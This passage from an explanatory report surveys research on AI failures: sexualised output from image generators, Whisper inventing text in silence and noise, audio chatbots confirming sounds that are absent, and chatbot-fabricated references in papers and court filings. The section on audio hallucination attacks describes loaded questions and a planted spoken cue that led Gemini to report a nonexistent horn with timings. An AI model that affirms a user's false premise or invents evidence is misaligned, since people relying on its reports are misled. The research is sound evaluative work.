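This similarity between women and men conflicts with the older studies, in which models sexualised women far more often. Better training data could explain the difference. As Taylor and colleagues note, Stability AI describes the data for Stable Diffusion 3.5 as including "filtered publicly available data", but this does not reveal what the company removed. F-Lite was trained on supposedly safe pictures, yet its ratings did not differ significantly from those for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Either both developers had filtered their data to a similar degree, or some of F-Lite's training pictures were suggestive despite being labelled safe.

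The methods also differ too much for a direct comparison. The older studies counted sexualised pictures, while Dinkar and colleagues compared average ratings, which can hide rare but serious failures. For example, 100 pictures average 1.25 if five score 6 and the rest score 1, but also if 25 score 2 and the rest score 1, in which case none of them is explicit. The raters also saw the prompt above each picture, so words such as "unkempt" or "alluring" may have influenced their answers.

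To find out whether the models have improved, researchers would have to give old and new models the same prompts and have the same raters judge the images without seeing the prompts. Without such a comparison, the 2025 result is a reason not to assume that the older percentages apply to current models, but it does not show that filtering solved the problem.

Few other studies have given innocent prompts to models from 2025 or 2026 and measured sexual content in the output. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI*, a 2024 survey by Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, described research on bias in models that combine pictures and text as "relatively minimal". Even fewer controlled tests start from a user's own photograph. The nearest equivalent is Steed and Caliskan's experiment with ten artificial faces.

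A proper test would run photographs of many clothed women and men with different skin tones through the same business templates several times. It could also test Lana Denina's claim that Remini had sexualised her because of her race. Wolfe and colleagues expected sexualisation to be worse for women of some races but did not test this.

### What counts as sexualised

The rate also depends on who or what judges the pictures. Wolfe and colleagues checked their detector on 200 VQGAN-CLIP pictures of 18-year-olds, half of them female. Two of the researchers labelled the pictures before seeing the detector's results.

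| Judge | Female pictures classed as sexualised | Male pictures classed as sexualised |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 47% | 3% |
| First researcher | 75% | 9% |
| Second researcher | 88% | 12% |

The detector found fewer sexualised pictures of each sex than either researcher did, so it did not create the difference between the sexes by being stricter with women. But by its count, pictures of women were about 16 times as likely to be sexualised as pictures of men, compared with seven or eight times by the researchers' counts.

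The study reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 for the three judges, which is usually considered good. This statistic measures how consistently the judges rate the same pictures high or low. It can be high even when one judge has a much stricter standard than another, so it does not show that the detector's percentages are right.

Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions. The detector's mildest sexual category covers pictures that are "sexually explicit but not necessarily pornographic". The researchers also counted suggestive poses and pictures of bodies without faces. VQGAN-CLIP often produced faceless bodies, which a headshot app would rarely do.

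People also disagree with one another. In the 2025 study, the raters' agreement was 0.57 on sexual content and 0.77 on skin tone, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Dinkar and colleagues chose young women who use social media as raters because they expected judgments of sexualisation to depend on experience. Older men or a developer's staff might have given different ratings.

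Denina's headshot in an unbuttoned blazer with nothing underneath shows how much the definition of a sexualised image matters. Steed and Caliskan would presumably have counted it as a low-cut top. An explicit-content detector might have passed it, and raters using a six-point scale might have given it anything from 2 to 5. The same neckline might be acceptable in a party picture but not in a work portrait. Testers of a headshot app should therefore check whether each picture suits the request, as well as whether it is explicit.

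### From a bare model to a finished app

None of these experiments included an app's templates or its training on a customer's selfies. Both can change these rates, as can the app's filters. Wolfe and colleagues did not test OpenAI's DALL·E because it included measures against bias that they could not identify or control for. They used open systems instead, which are easier to study but may have fewer safeguards.

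Filters may also remove nudity more reliably than milder sexualisation. Suppose a model without a filter makes 1,000 business portraits of women, of which 10 are nude and 100 show an unbuttoned blazer with nothing underneath. If a filter blocks nine in ten of the nude pictures and one in ten of the blazer pictures, one nude picture and 90 blazer pictures get through. A study of the unfiltered model would overstate the app's nudity problem about tenfold, but would be nearly right about the blazer pictures. Developers can test a model with and without its filter before release, but outsiders usually cannot switch the filter off.

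## Experiments with speech, noise and silence

Speech-to-text tools are easier to test for invented content than chatbots or image generators. If a recording contains no speech, any words in the transcript are wrong, so testers don't have to look up references or judge whether an image is sexualised. Most published experiments use OpenAI's Whisper, which anyone can download and run.

### Interviews with and without aphasia

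The best-known experiment, reported in *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), used nearly 40 hours of English interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive. Some of the 437 speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and fills speech with long pauses, and the others formed a control group. The speakers retold fairy tales, described pictures and talked about their lives. The researchers cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, averaging ten seconds.

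The researchers sent every segment to OpenAI's online Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023. They give the dates of the runs but not the model version. Invented text tended to change between runs while the correct part stayed the same, so they used software to pick out segments whose two transcripts differed and ran longer than the speech. They then checked these segments by hand. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl in the April run and one about dipping sticks in egg wash in the May run.

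Whisper invented a phrase or sentence for 187 segments (1.4%) in at least one of the two runs. Across both runs, 312 of the 26,280 transcripts (1.2%) contained an invention. Both figures are probably too low, because the method misses any invention that was the same in both runs.

Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the 312 transcripts as harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, false names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and "false authority", such as made-up web addresses, in 8%. In one case a sentence about a boy and an umbrella grew into a passage about a "terror knife" and killings. But the 38% also includes some fairly mild errors, such as "Thank you for watching!" after a sentence about Cinderella, which counts as false authority.

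Whisper invented text for 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. The gap remained when researchers compared speakers of similar age, sex, race and education. They suspected that pauses caused it, because on average 41% of a recording from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group.

The evidence linking silence to inventions is real but modest. Within the aphasia group, segments with inventions were 42.4% silent on average, compared with 40.6% for the rest. In the statistical model, going from 15% to 41% silence raised the odds of an invention by only about 28%. With pauses and word count taken into account, aphasia itself still raised the odds by about 44%, although that estimate was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Something else about the speech of people with aphasia may also matter.

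In December 2023 the researchers ran the 187 segments again, and only 12 still produced invented text. These segments had failed in 83% of the spring runs, so chance cannot explain the drop. Koenecke and colleagues attribute it to updates to Whisper in late November. It is less clear whether the overall rate fell, because a fresh sample of 250 segments produced one new invention, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 2%.

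### The chance of a clean transcript

A rate of 1% per segment sounds low, but a long recording has many segments. Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper*, a post on a linguistics blog, worked out the chance that an interview of 100 segments, about 17 minutes at ten seconds each, contains no invention:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So 63% of such interviews would contain at least one. For speakers with aphasia, the post uses a rate of 1.9% and gets a 15% chance of a clean transcript. The 1.9% seems to be a misreading, because 0.019 is the p-value Koenecke and colleagues report for the difference between the groups. The correct rate, 1.7%, gives an 18% chance.

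The calculation assumes that every segment has the same independent chance of failing. A reader of the blog doubted this and suggested that errors cluster in recordings with a particular kind of noise. Suppose that nine recordings in ten have no errors and that Whisper invents text for 10% of the segments in the tenth. The average is still 1% per segment, but at least 90% of recordings are free of errors instead of 37%. The errors affect fewer people, but those people get much worse transcripts.

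Other figures for Whisper sound much worse because they are rates per transcript rather than per segment. Language Log quotes an Associated Press report in which a University of Michigan researcher found invented text in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings. If each segment had an independent 1% chance of containing invented text, a 27-minute recording of 160 segments would have an 80% chance of containing at least one such error.

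### Is the fault specific to Whisper?

Koenecke and colleagues also gave the 187 segments to speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI between April 2023 and January 2024. They found no comparable inventions and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at that time.

The researchers had chosen these segments because Whisper had failed on them, so the comparison favoured its rivals. A service that invented text for a random 1% of segments would have a 15% chance of transcribing all 187 without inventing any. It's unlikely that all five passed by chance, but the test could easily have missed a fault in one of them, especially a fault triggered by other kinds of recording.

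Later work found that Nvidia's speech recognisers also invent text, as OpenAI's Whisper does. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia recognisers on recordings of companies' calls with investors. They picked the clips on which the seven systems disagreed most, and paid annotators to mark words that matched nothing in the sound. Among 3,611 clips, Whisper large-v3 invented text for 24% and the Nvidia systems for 30–34%. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the clips were unusually hard. The researchers did not test any of the five services in the earlier comparison. The systems shared many of their inventions, such as "thank you" and "okay".

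Koenecke and colleagues suspected that Whisper relied too heavily on language modelling. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) complicates that explanation by comparing Whisper with newer recognisers that contain a full language model. With 30% of the audio blanked out, Whisper large-v3 inserted 10,365 words and one version of IBM's Granite-Speech inserted 10,187, but the small Qwen3 recogniser inserted only 1,353. Granite heavily compresses the sound before passing it to the language model, which the study links to endless repetition. How much of the sound reaches the language model may therefore matter more than whether a recogniser contains one.

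### 300,000 sounds without speech

The interviews all contained speech, so an annotator had to decide which words were invented. In their 2025 study, Barański and colleagues avoided this by giving Whisper large-v3 only sounds without speech. Most of the 301,317 files came from AudioSet, a collection of short YouTube clips. The rest were from smaller sound collections, except for about 9,300 files of pure silence or artificial noise. The researchers removed everything labelled as speech or singing. They also removed all music, because the labels did not reliably show which pieces had vocals.

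Whisper wrote words for 40.3% of the files. The type of sound made little difference, with rates from 31% for background noise to 49% for sounds with no clear source. A few of these transcriptions are defensible, such as "meow", which a human captioner might well write for a cat.

Among the 121,378 invented texts, only 1,270 different ones appeared more than once, but they made up two-thirds of the total. Besides the thanks and subtitle credits, they included "I'm not sure what I'm doing here".

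Length mattered more than the type of sound. The researchers cut or looped 200 of the sounds to fixed lengths, and Whisper wrote words for 52% of them at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty. They then took 80 spoken sentences that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added noise before them, after them or both. Loops or known invented phrases appeared in 0.3% of the transcripts with one second of noise, 12% with ten seconds and 45% with thirty. The researchers think the extra rules Whisper applies to recordings longer than its 30-second segments may add to the problem. A developer who tested only single sentences, trimmed at both ends, would have seen almost none of these errors.

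Barański and colleagues compiled the repeated phrases into a list for deletion, which they call a "bag of hallucinations". To be included, a phrase had to occur at least five times in the experiment and be improbable in ordinary English. "Thanks for watching" qualifies, but the most commonly invented phrase, "Thank you", does not because people say it too often for software to delete it safely.

On a new set of sentences with added noise, deleting loops and listed phrases cut Whisper's word error rate from 105% to 17%. Running a voice detector first, so that Whisper received only the parts with speech, cut the rate to 8%, and using both methods cut it to 6.5%. The study also reports that no hallucinations remained after deletion, but this result is circular because the software that counted hallucinations looked for the same loops and phrases that the researchers had deleted.

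Voice detectors also make mistakes. *Calm-Whisper* reports that a version of the same detector recognised only 61% of the clips in another noise collection as free of speech. The rest would have gone on to Whisper.

### Retraining part of the decoder

In *Calm-Whisper*, researchers tried to fix the model itself. Whisper's decoder has 32 layers, each with 20 numbered *attention heads*, small units that select which of the words already written influence the next one. The researchers switched off one head number at a time across all layers and played the model 8,732 short clips of city noise, such as air conditioners and street music. Heads 1, 6 and 11 contributed most to the invented text. They then retrained only those heads on 105 hours of noise and music paired with blank transcripts.

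| Version of Whisper large-v3 | Noise clips with any output | Word error rate, clear audiobooks | Word error rate, harder audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Three heads switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Three heads retrained | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| Whole decoder retrained | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

Retraining the three heads removed more than four-fifths of the invented transcriptions, with almost no loss of accuracy on audiobooks. Retraining the whole decoder on noise alone ruined it, apparently by teaching it to output no text.

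The three head numbers refer to 96 heads, three in each of 32 layers, and nothing in the design makes head 1 in one layer do the same job as head 1 in the next. Switching off a fourth head raised the rate of inventions again, to 29%. The experiment therefore showed where intervening is useful, but did not isolate a single faulty part.

The original model's 99.97% is far above the 40.3% in the study by Barański and colleagues, although both studies tested large-v3. The gap is partly because *Calm-Whisper* counted any output, even a full stop, while the other study required letters or digits. But punctuation cannot explain the whole gap, because the model returned the word "so" for 55% of the clips in *Calm-Whisper*. The software used to run the model probably matters too. Barański and colleagues used OpenAI's own program, which has settings for skipping segments that seem to contain no speech,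 while *Calm-Whisper* used a version from another distributor. Zolkepli points out that some software for running Whisper in commercial products leaves those settings out. A company that uses the same model in its product can therefore get many more inventions than OpenAI's own program would produce.

*Calm-Whisper* also checked accuracy only on English audiobooks, which can hide damage from retraining. Zolkepli tested two versions of Whisper that other developers had adapted for Malay, partly by training on audio without speech. One wrote words for only 17% of silent clips, compared with 62% for large-v3, but it also recovered only 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 70%. The other matched large-v3 on English audiobooks but became almost useless in most of the 58 languages tested. Specialising in Malay may have caused much of this damage, but a test on English audiobooks would still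 have missed it.

The best version that Zolkepli trained with spoken stock phrases wrote words for one of 42 silent clips, compared with 26 for the original, and recovered more of the spoken phrases. But it still wrote words for 48% of 4,421 real recordings without voices, and its accuracy fell slightly in English and more in other languages.

### How word error rate hides an invented sentence

Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, give the formula for this score:

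word error rate = (S + I + D) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced, I the number it inserted, D the number it left out, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. The rate can exceed 100% because a system can insert more words than the speaker said.

Suppose a doctor dictates 160 words. One tool makes eight small errors, such as "a" for "the". Another gets every word right but adds "The patient should take two tablets every night". That sentence has eight words, so both tools have an error rate of 8/160, or 5%. The errors in the first transcript probably wouldn't mislead a reader, but the reader has no way to spot the added sentence in the second without listening to the recording.

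Averaging also hides rare inventions. The speakers in the *Careless Whisper* recordings said roughly 189,000 words. If Whisper had added ten words to each of the 187 affected segments, the 1,870 insertions would have raised the word error rate by only about one percentage point. A developer could lower the rate by the same amount without removing any inventions, for instance by handling accents better.

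Frieske and Shi tested this blind spot by training recognisers on audiobooks after pairing some recordings with unrelated transcripts, which makes a model more likely to invent text. One of these recognisers had an error rate of 6.99% on the clearest test recordings, slightly better than the 7.27% of a model with correct training data. On three other test sets it was 0.4 to 2 percentage points worse, so the scores showed some damage, but nobody could have identified what kind from them. In the *HALAS* recordings, annotators found invented text in transcripts with error rates as low as 6.25%, which can mean one wrong word in sixteen.

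Word error rate can also make a rare fault look common. One Malay version of Whisper had a word error rate of 61% on Malay speech, which fell to 34% when Zolkepli left out the 1% of clips on which the model had repeated itself over and over.

The formula gives no score for a recording without speech, because it divides by N, which is zero. Standard test sets therefore consist of speech, and often of clean speech. Zolkepli searched several collections for obvious failures by large-v3, meaning endless repetition or words transcribed where a voice detector found no speech. He found them in 55% of AudioSet clips, 0.4% of clips from a collection of podcasts and videos cut to contain only speech, and 0.01% of carefully read recordings. A developer who tested only on carefully read recordings would need about 10,000 clips to expect one failure.

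*Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* (2024) defines a better measure, the "fabrication rate", which counts runs of several wrong or inserted words per hour of audio. With a minimum run of five words, the doctor's first tool would score zero if its errors were scattered, and the second would score one.

Software is still poor at detecting invented text in transcripts of real speech. In *HALAS*, the best detector for Whisper large-v3 caught 59% of the transcripts that contained invented text, and nearly half of its alarms were false. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini caught 63%, but 70% of its alarms were false, even though it could compare each transcript with the correct one.

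### Chatbots that listen

Chatbots that take in audio directly can report a sound that isn't there, or accept a user's false description of a recording. The 2025 survey *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* cites a 2024 experiment in which such models described recordings accurately but did badly when asked whether a particular sound was present.

Some models now do well when asked about sounds that are absent from a recording. *SpotSound* (2026) tested this on two sets of recordings. The open model Audio Flamingo 3 answered correctly 95% and 92% of the time, and Kimi-Audio 61% and 41%.

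A good score on direct questions can be misleading, however. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used both direct and loaded questions about absent sounds. For a recording of ocean waves, they asked directly whether seagulls were audible. In the loaded version, they assumed the seagulls were there and asked how far away they seemed. Some of the absent sounds suited the scene and others were unrelated to it. The table shows how often four of the six models accepted that the sound was there.

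| Model | Unrelated sound, direct question | Unrelated sound, loaded question | Plausible sound, direct question | Plausible sound, loaded question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11% | 60% | 22% | 71% |
| GPT-4 Audio | 24% | 84% | 64% | 91% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 2% | 87% | 16% | 89% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 23% | 76% | 21% | 86% |

Audio Flamingo 3 was nearly perfect when asked directly whether an unrelated sound was present, but failed 87% of the loaded questions, which assumed that it was. The model could evidently detect that the sound was missing, but usually did not use that information to answer the loaded questions. A developer who tested only direct questions would have concluded that the problem was almost solved. Another language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 92% of a sample.

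Speech in a recording can mislead a model in the same way. The researchers added a voice wondering aloud about a car horn to the start of a piece of music. Gemini 3 Pro then described a nonexistent "horn" sound over the band and, when asked, gave its timing as 0:08 to 0:12. The frog in the Utah police report may have come from a similar mistake.

*MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, September 2026), a harder test, suggests that newer models still have the problem. It tested ten models on 12,000 misleading or unanswerable questions about 3,000 clips. Half the questions were about the clip itself, such as how many times a cat meows in a recording of a doorbell, and half were about outside facts. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August 2026, gave unsupported answers to 36.5% of all questions. Every model failed more than half the time on questions about what was in a piece of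 music or a non-speech sound. All ten did best on speech, perhaps because models can check claims about words more easily than claims about rhythm or instruments.

Soi and colleagues accepted "I can't tell" as a valid answer, which some earlier tests had marked as an error. When human annotators regraded answers from two of those tests, they found far fewer hallucinations than the original scoring had. But the new questions are deliberately difficult, so 36.5% is not the error rate in ordinary conversation. Users do ask loaded questions without meaning to, for example when they upload a file and ask for an opinion of "my music".

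Seth and colleagues tried two remedies on another model, Qwen2.5-Omni. Telling it to think step by step reduced its errors on direct questions but raised them on loaded questions about unrelated sounds from 69% to 83%. Training it on pairs of good and bad answers cut errors on those loaded questions to 39%, but errors on direct questions about plausible sounds rose from 28% to 33%.

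## Counts of invented references in published papers and court filings

Experiments measure how often chatbots invent references when asked for them, but not how many of those references end up in published papers and court filings. Researchers have checked the reference lists of millions of published papers, and a legal scholar has collected court decisions about invented cases. The counts of papers all show a rise in invented references by 2025, but the two largest differ about twentyfold on how common they are in biomedical papers.

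### The rise above the old level of unmatched titles

Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. The preprints, which authors post before a journal has reviewed them, came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The other papers were a 10% random sample of PubMed Central, which holds peer-reviewed biomedical articles.

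They worked in five steps.

1. Software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in two large catalogues of academic work, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found 95.1% of the titles.
2. Many of the others belonged to websites, news articles and other non-academic sources. A language model picked these out, and excluding them left 2.33% of references unmatched.
3. The software had misread some titles. Correcting these and searching again cut the unmatched share to 1.54%.
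4. The researchers looked up the remainder in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if they found a clear match or several papers that cited a work with the same title.
5. They tracked the share that was still unmatched over time, and counted only the rise above its level before 2023.

The last step is needed because catalogues miss some real works and software misreads some references. Suppose 100 out of every 10,000 references were unmatched in 2022, and 139 in 2025. The method would attribute the extra 39, or 0.39% of references, to chatbots, but could not identify which of the 139 they were.

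| Collection | Estimated share of references fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

PubMed Central accounts for almost two-thirds of the monthly total because it is so large. Its figure is about ten times what the sample alone would give, so the researchers evidently scaled it up to the whole collection. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assuming the trends continued until December.

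The researchers consider this a lower bound. The fourth step, for example, could let through an invented title that several papers had copied from one another. They found a growing number of works that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them.

But the estimate could also be too high, because it assumes that ordinary mismatches stayed at their old level. If recent papers cite more new work that the catalogues have not yet listed, part of the rise has nothing to do with chatbots. One reason to think chatbots caused much of the rise is that fabricated references were more common in arXiv fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing. The correlation was 0.44, which would account for about a fifth of the variation between fields. The same pattern held for individual papers.

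### Thinly spread and hard to catch

Invented references were spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Both shares rose more on SSRN, by 7.4 and 2.0 points. If one of a paper's 50 references is invented, a reviewer who checks five at random has only a 10% chance of finding it.

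Inexperienced authors and small teams were more likely to cite works that do not exist. On arXiv, last authors on such papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. The invented references also tended to credit prominent people. When the named author was real, that person had on average 69% more publications than authors named in comparable real references. One would expect this from a model that writes familiar names more readily than obscure ones.

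Volunteer moderators screen submissions to arXiv, but they don't systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected, and estimated that by August 2025, 2.2% of the references in them were fabricated. Rejecting these manuscripts kept out some invented references, but an estimated 78.8% got through.

Journals were only slightly better at removing fabricated references. The researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central, and 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. Reviewers and editors therefore removed at most about one in seven, and some of those may have disappeared only because the authors rewrote a passage. Rates were lower in the most influential journals and higher in the least influential, but did not vary consistently with influence in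 between.

### The audit in *The Lancet*

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a second large audit in *The Lancet*. It covered 2.5 million papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, from January 2023 to February 18, 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes their method.

Many references in PubMed Central carry an identifier, a number that belongs to one paper in the PubMed database. The team's software looked up the paper with that number and compared its details with the reference. If the details differed and several filters found no harmless explanation, the software searched for the cited title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The researchers classed a reference as fabricated if its title was in none of the four. If the title existed but the identifier belonged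 to another paper, they classed the reference as an ordinary error.

A study of 97.1 million references found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. This rose to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. One paper in 277 is about 36 in 10,000, so affected papers in early 2026 had an average of about 1.6 fabricated references each.

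Some papers had far more fabricated references, such as a 2025 article on a surgical technique in which 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. All 18 were on the article's narrow subject and credited to real urologists. Review articles had 57% more fabricated references per paper than other articles, perhaps partly because their reference lists tend to be longer.

The researchers don't blame chatbots for every case. Two authors shared 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria. The researchers saw this as a possible sign of a paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent manuscripts. Paper mills may also use chatbots.

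The increase began in mid-2024, well over a year after the release of ChatGPT. Topaz and colleagues point out that biomedical papers take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication. But preprints appear much sooner, and Zhao and colleagues found that invented references in preprints rose most steeply at about the same time. They suggest that people began to rely on chatbots for references once the products could search the web. Search can make each reference more reliable and still increase the number of invented ones in print, if it leads authors to take many more references from chatbots.

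The software was right about 91% of the references it classed as fabricated, which would mean that about 3,700 of the 4,046 were invented. The team did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that the software found (Practical Neurology, *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature*, 2026). Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked "considerable details about the methods" (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

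### Why the two audits disagree

Both audits found a steep rise, and both covered PubMed Central, so their results for late 2025 should be similar. They are not.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical references checked | 19.2 million | 97.1 million |
| Average references checked per paper | 51 | 39 |
| Period compared | August 2025 | October to December 2025 |
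| Fabricated per 10,000 references | 27 | about 1.3 |
| Fabricated per 10,000 papers | about 1,400 | 51 |

The first audit's rate is about 20 times the second's per reference and 27 times per paper. Its estimate for August 2025 alone, 8,140 fabricated references, is twice what the second audit found in more than three years. The size of the collections cannot explain the difference, because both cover roughly 55,000 to 65,000 papers a month.

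The most likely cause is that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with an identifier. This excluded 23% of the 125.6 million references in the papers they studied, according to HealthDay (2026). A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article argued that the most blatant fakes are probably among the excluded references, though nobody knows how many there are. Few journals ask authors for PubMed numbers, so a publisher or PubMed Central probably adds them by looking up each reference. They would find no number for a paper that doesn't exist.

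Some fabricated references do have an identifier. Rao and colleagues describe an early test in which ChatGPT itself attached the PubMed numbers of unrelated papers to five invented titles. Chatbots can also produce a false reference from a real number that a user supplies. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, report that two neuroscientists gave Microsoft's Copilot a list of PubMed numbers to convert into formatted references for a commentary in the journal *PNAS*. Most of the dozen or so references in the published version matched nothing in public databases, and *PNAS* retracted the commentary in July 2026. The *Lancet* method is well suited to catching errors like these, but they may be a small minority.

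A rough calculation shows that the exclusion could account for the whole gap. Of 10,000 biomedical references from late 2025, 7,700 would have an identifier and 2,300 would not. By Zhao and colleagues' estimate, 27 of the 10,000 would be fabricated. At the rate Topaz and colleagues found, only one of those would be among the 7,700 with an identifier. The other 26 would be among the 2,300 without one, a rate of 1.1%. That is believable, and lower than the estimated rate for all references on SSRN.

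It is unclear whether the *Lancet* audit included references that had a DOI but no PubMed number. Badalova and Mayr (2026), who compare the two audits in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, write that either was enough, but HealthDay and Practical Neurology mention only PubMed numbers. If a DOI was enough, the audit would have covered more references invented by chatbots, which often supply DOIs, and the exclusion would explain less of the gap.

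The audits may also treat badly garbled references differently. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, learned from Google Scholar that a dental journal had cited a paper under his name that he did not recognise. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*. Zhao and colleagues would count such a reference if the title was different enough from the real one. The *Lancet* team's filters might remove it as a distorted version of a real paper.

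Finally, part of the rise that Zhao and colleagues measured may not be fabrication, but this would explain the whole gap only if it were true of about 95% of the rise in biomedical papers. Their figure is therefore probably closer to the truth, even if it is somewhat too high.

Researchers could settle the matter by applying both methods to the same papers. A random sample of 1,000 biomedical papers from late 2025 would contain about 50,000 references. About 135 of them would be fabricated if Zhao and colleagues are right, but only six or seven at the *Lancet* team's rate. If about 1.5% of titles failed to match, people would have to check 750 references by hand. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people for about a month to check 2,530. The researchers should report results separately for references with and without an identifier.

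### Conference papers in computer science

Computer science conferences are easier to audit because their papers mostly cite work in a few good databases. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading computational linguistics conferences. Software checked only references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv, and flagged those whose titles it could not find. The researchers then checked the flagged references by hand, stopping at the first fabricated one in each paper.

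The researchers found 295 affected papers, 20 from 2024 (0.3%) and 275 from 2025 (2.6%). More than half, 154, came from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences, where 3.7% of papers were affected. Because the researchers stopped at the first fabrication in each paper, their count doesn't show what share of references were fabricated. They also counted references to real papers if at least two details, such as title and authors, were wrong.

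The software flagged at least one reference in 2,950 papers, but hand checks found no confirmed fabrication in nine out of ten of them. Of the 77 papers with four or more flagged references, 59 contained a confirmed fabrication. Missing titles are therefore strong evidence against an author only when there are several in the same paper.

Xu and colleagues studied 56,381 papers on AI and computer security from 2020 to 2025 and found a smaller rise. After checking by hand, they judged that 604 papers (1.07%) had at least one invalid reference. The share was 1.61% in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% in the previous five years. That earlier average includes papers from before ChatGPT, when people were already citing untraceable works, so chatbots can't be blamed for every invalid reference.

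*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counted references to works that do not exist and references that gave a real title with a substantially wrong author list, but ignored wrong years and venues. It estimates that about one in twenty 2025 papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and at USENIX Security had at least two such references. Some award-winning papers contained them too. The numbers are smaller in computing education, where *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 fabricated references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

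### Court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept a public database of court decisions about AI-generated errors since April 2025. It contained 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

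This is a count of decisions, not of invented cases, and one decision can concern a single false citation or dozens. The database also includes real cases that a filing misrepresented. Charlotin's entry for a British immigration case from November 2025, for example, lists one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones. A filing enters the database only if somebody notices the error and the court writes about it.

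Vaquill (2026) reports that 1,492 of the 2,184 decisions listed on October 10 came from the United States, but Americans are not necessarily the worst offenders, because American court records are easier to search. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British list reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. These people often cannot afford a lawyer and may have no access to a legal database to check a chatbot's answer.

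New cases in the database may have become less frequent. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

Part of the decline may be due to delays in finding cases. The database grew by about 1,620 decisions between late December and November 23, but the quarterly figures add up to 1,390, so about 230 of the additions were probably older decisions. The counts for the latest quarters may also rise as more cases are found. Judges also rule weeks or months after a filing, so a decision in September may concern a chatbot's answer from the spring.

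No equally recent count exists for scientific papers. The two large audits stop in August 2025 and February 2026, too early to test a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) at the end of November, which suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past".

### Penalties and screening

Courts have fined lawyers, barred them from practising before particular judges and changed their own rules. One US state now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A federal magistrate judge in Delaware imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers but spared a third, who had received the filing at the last minute (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

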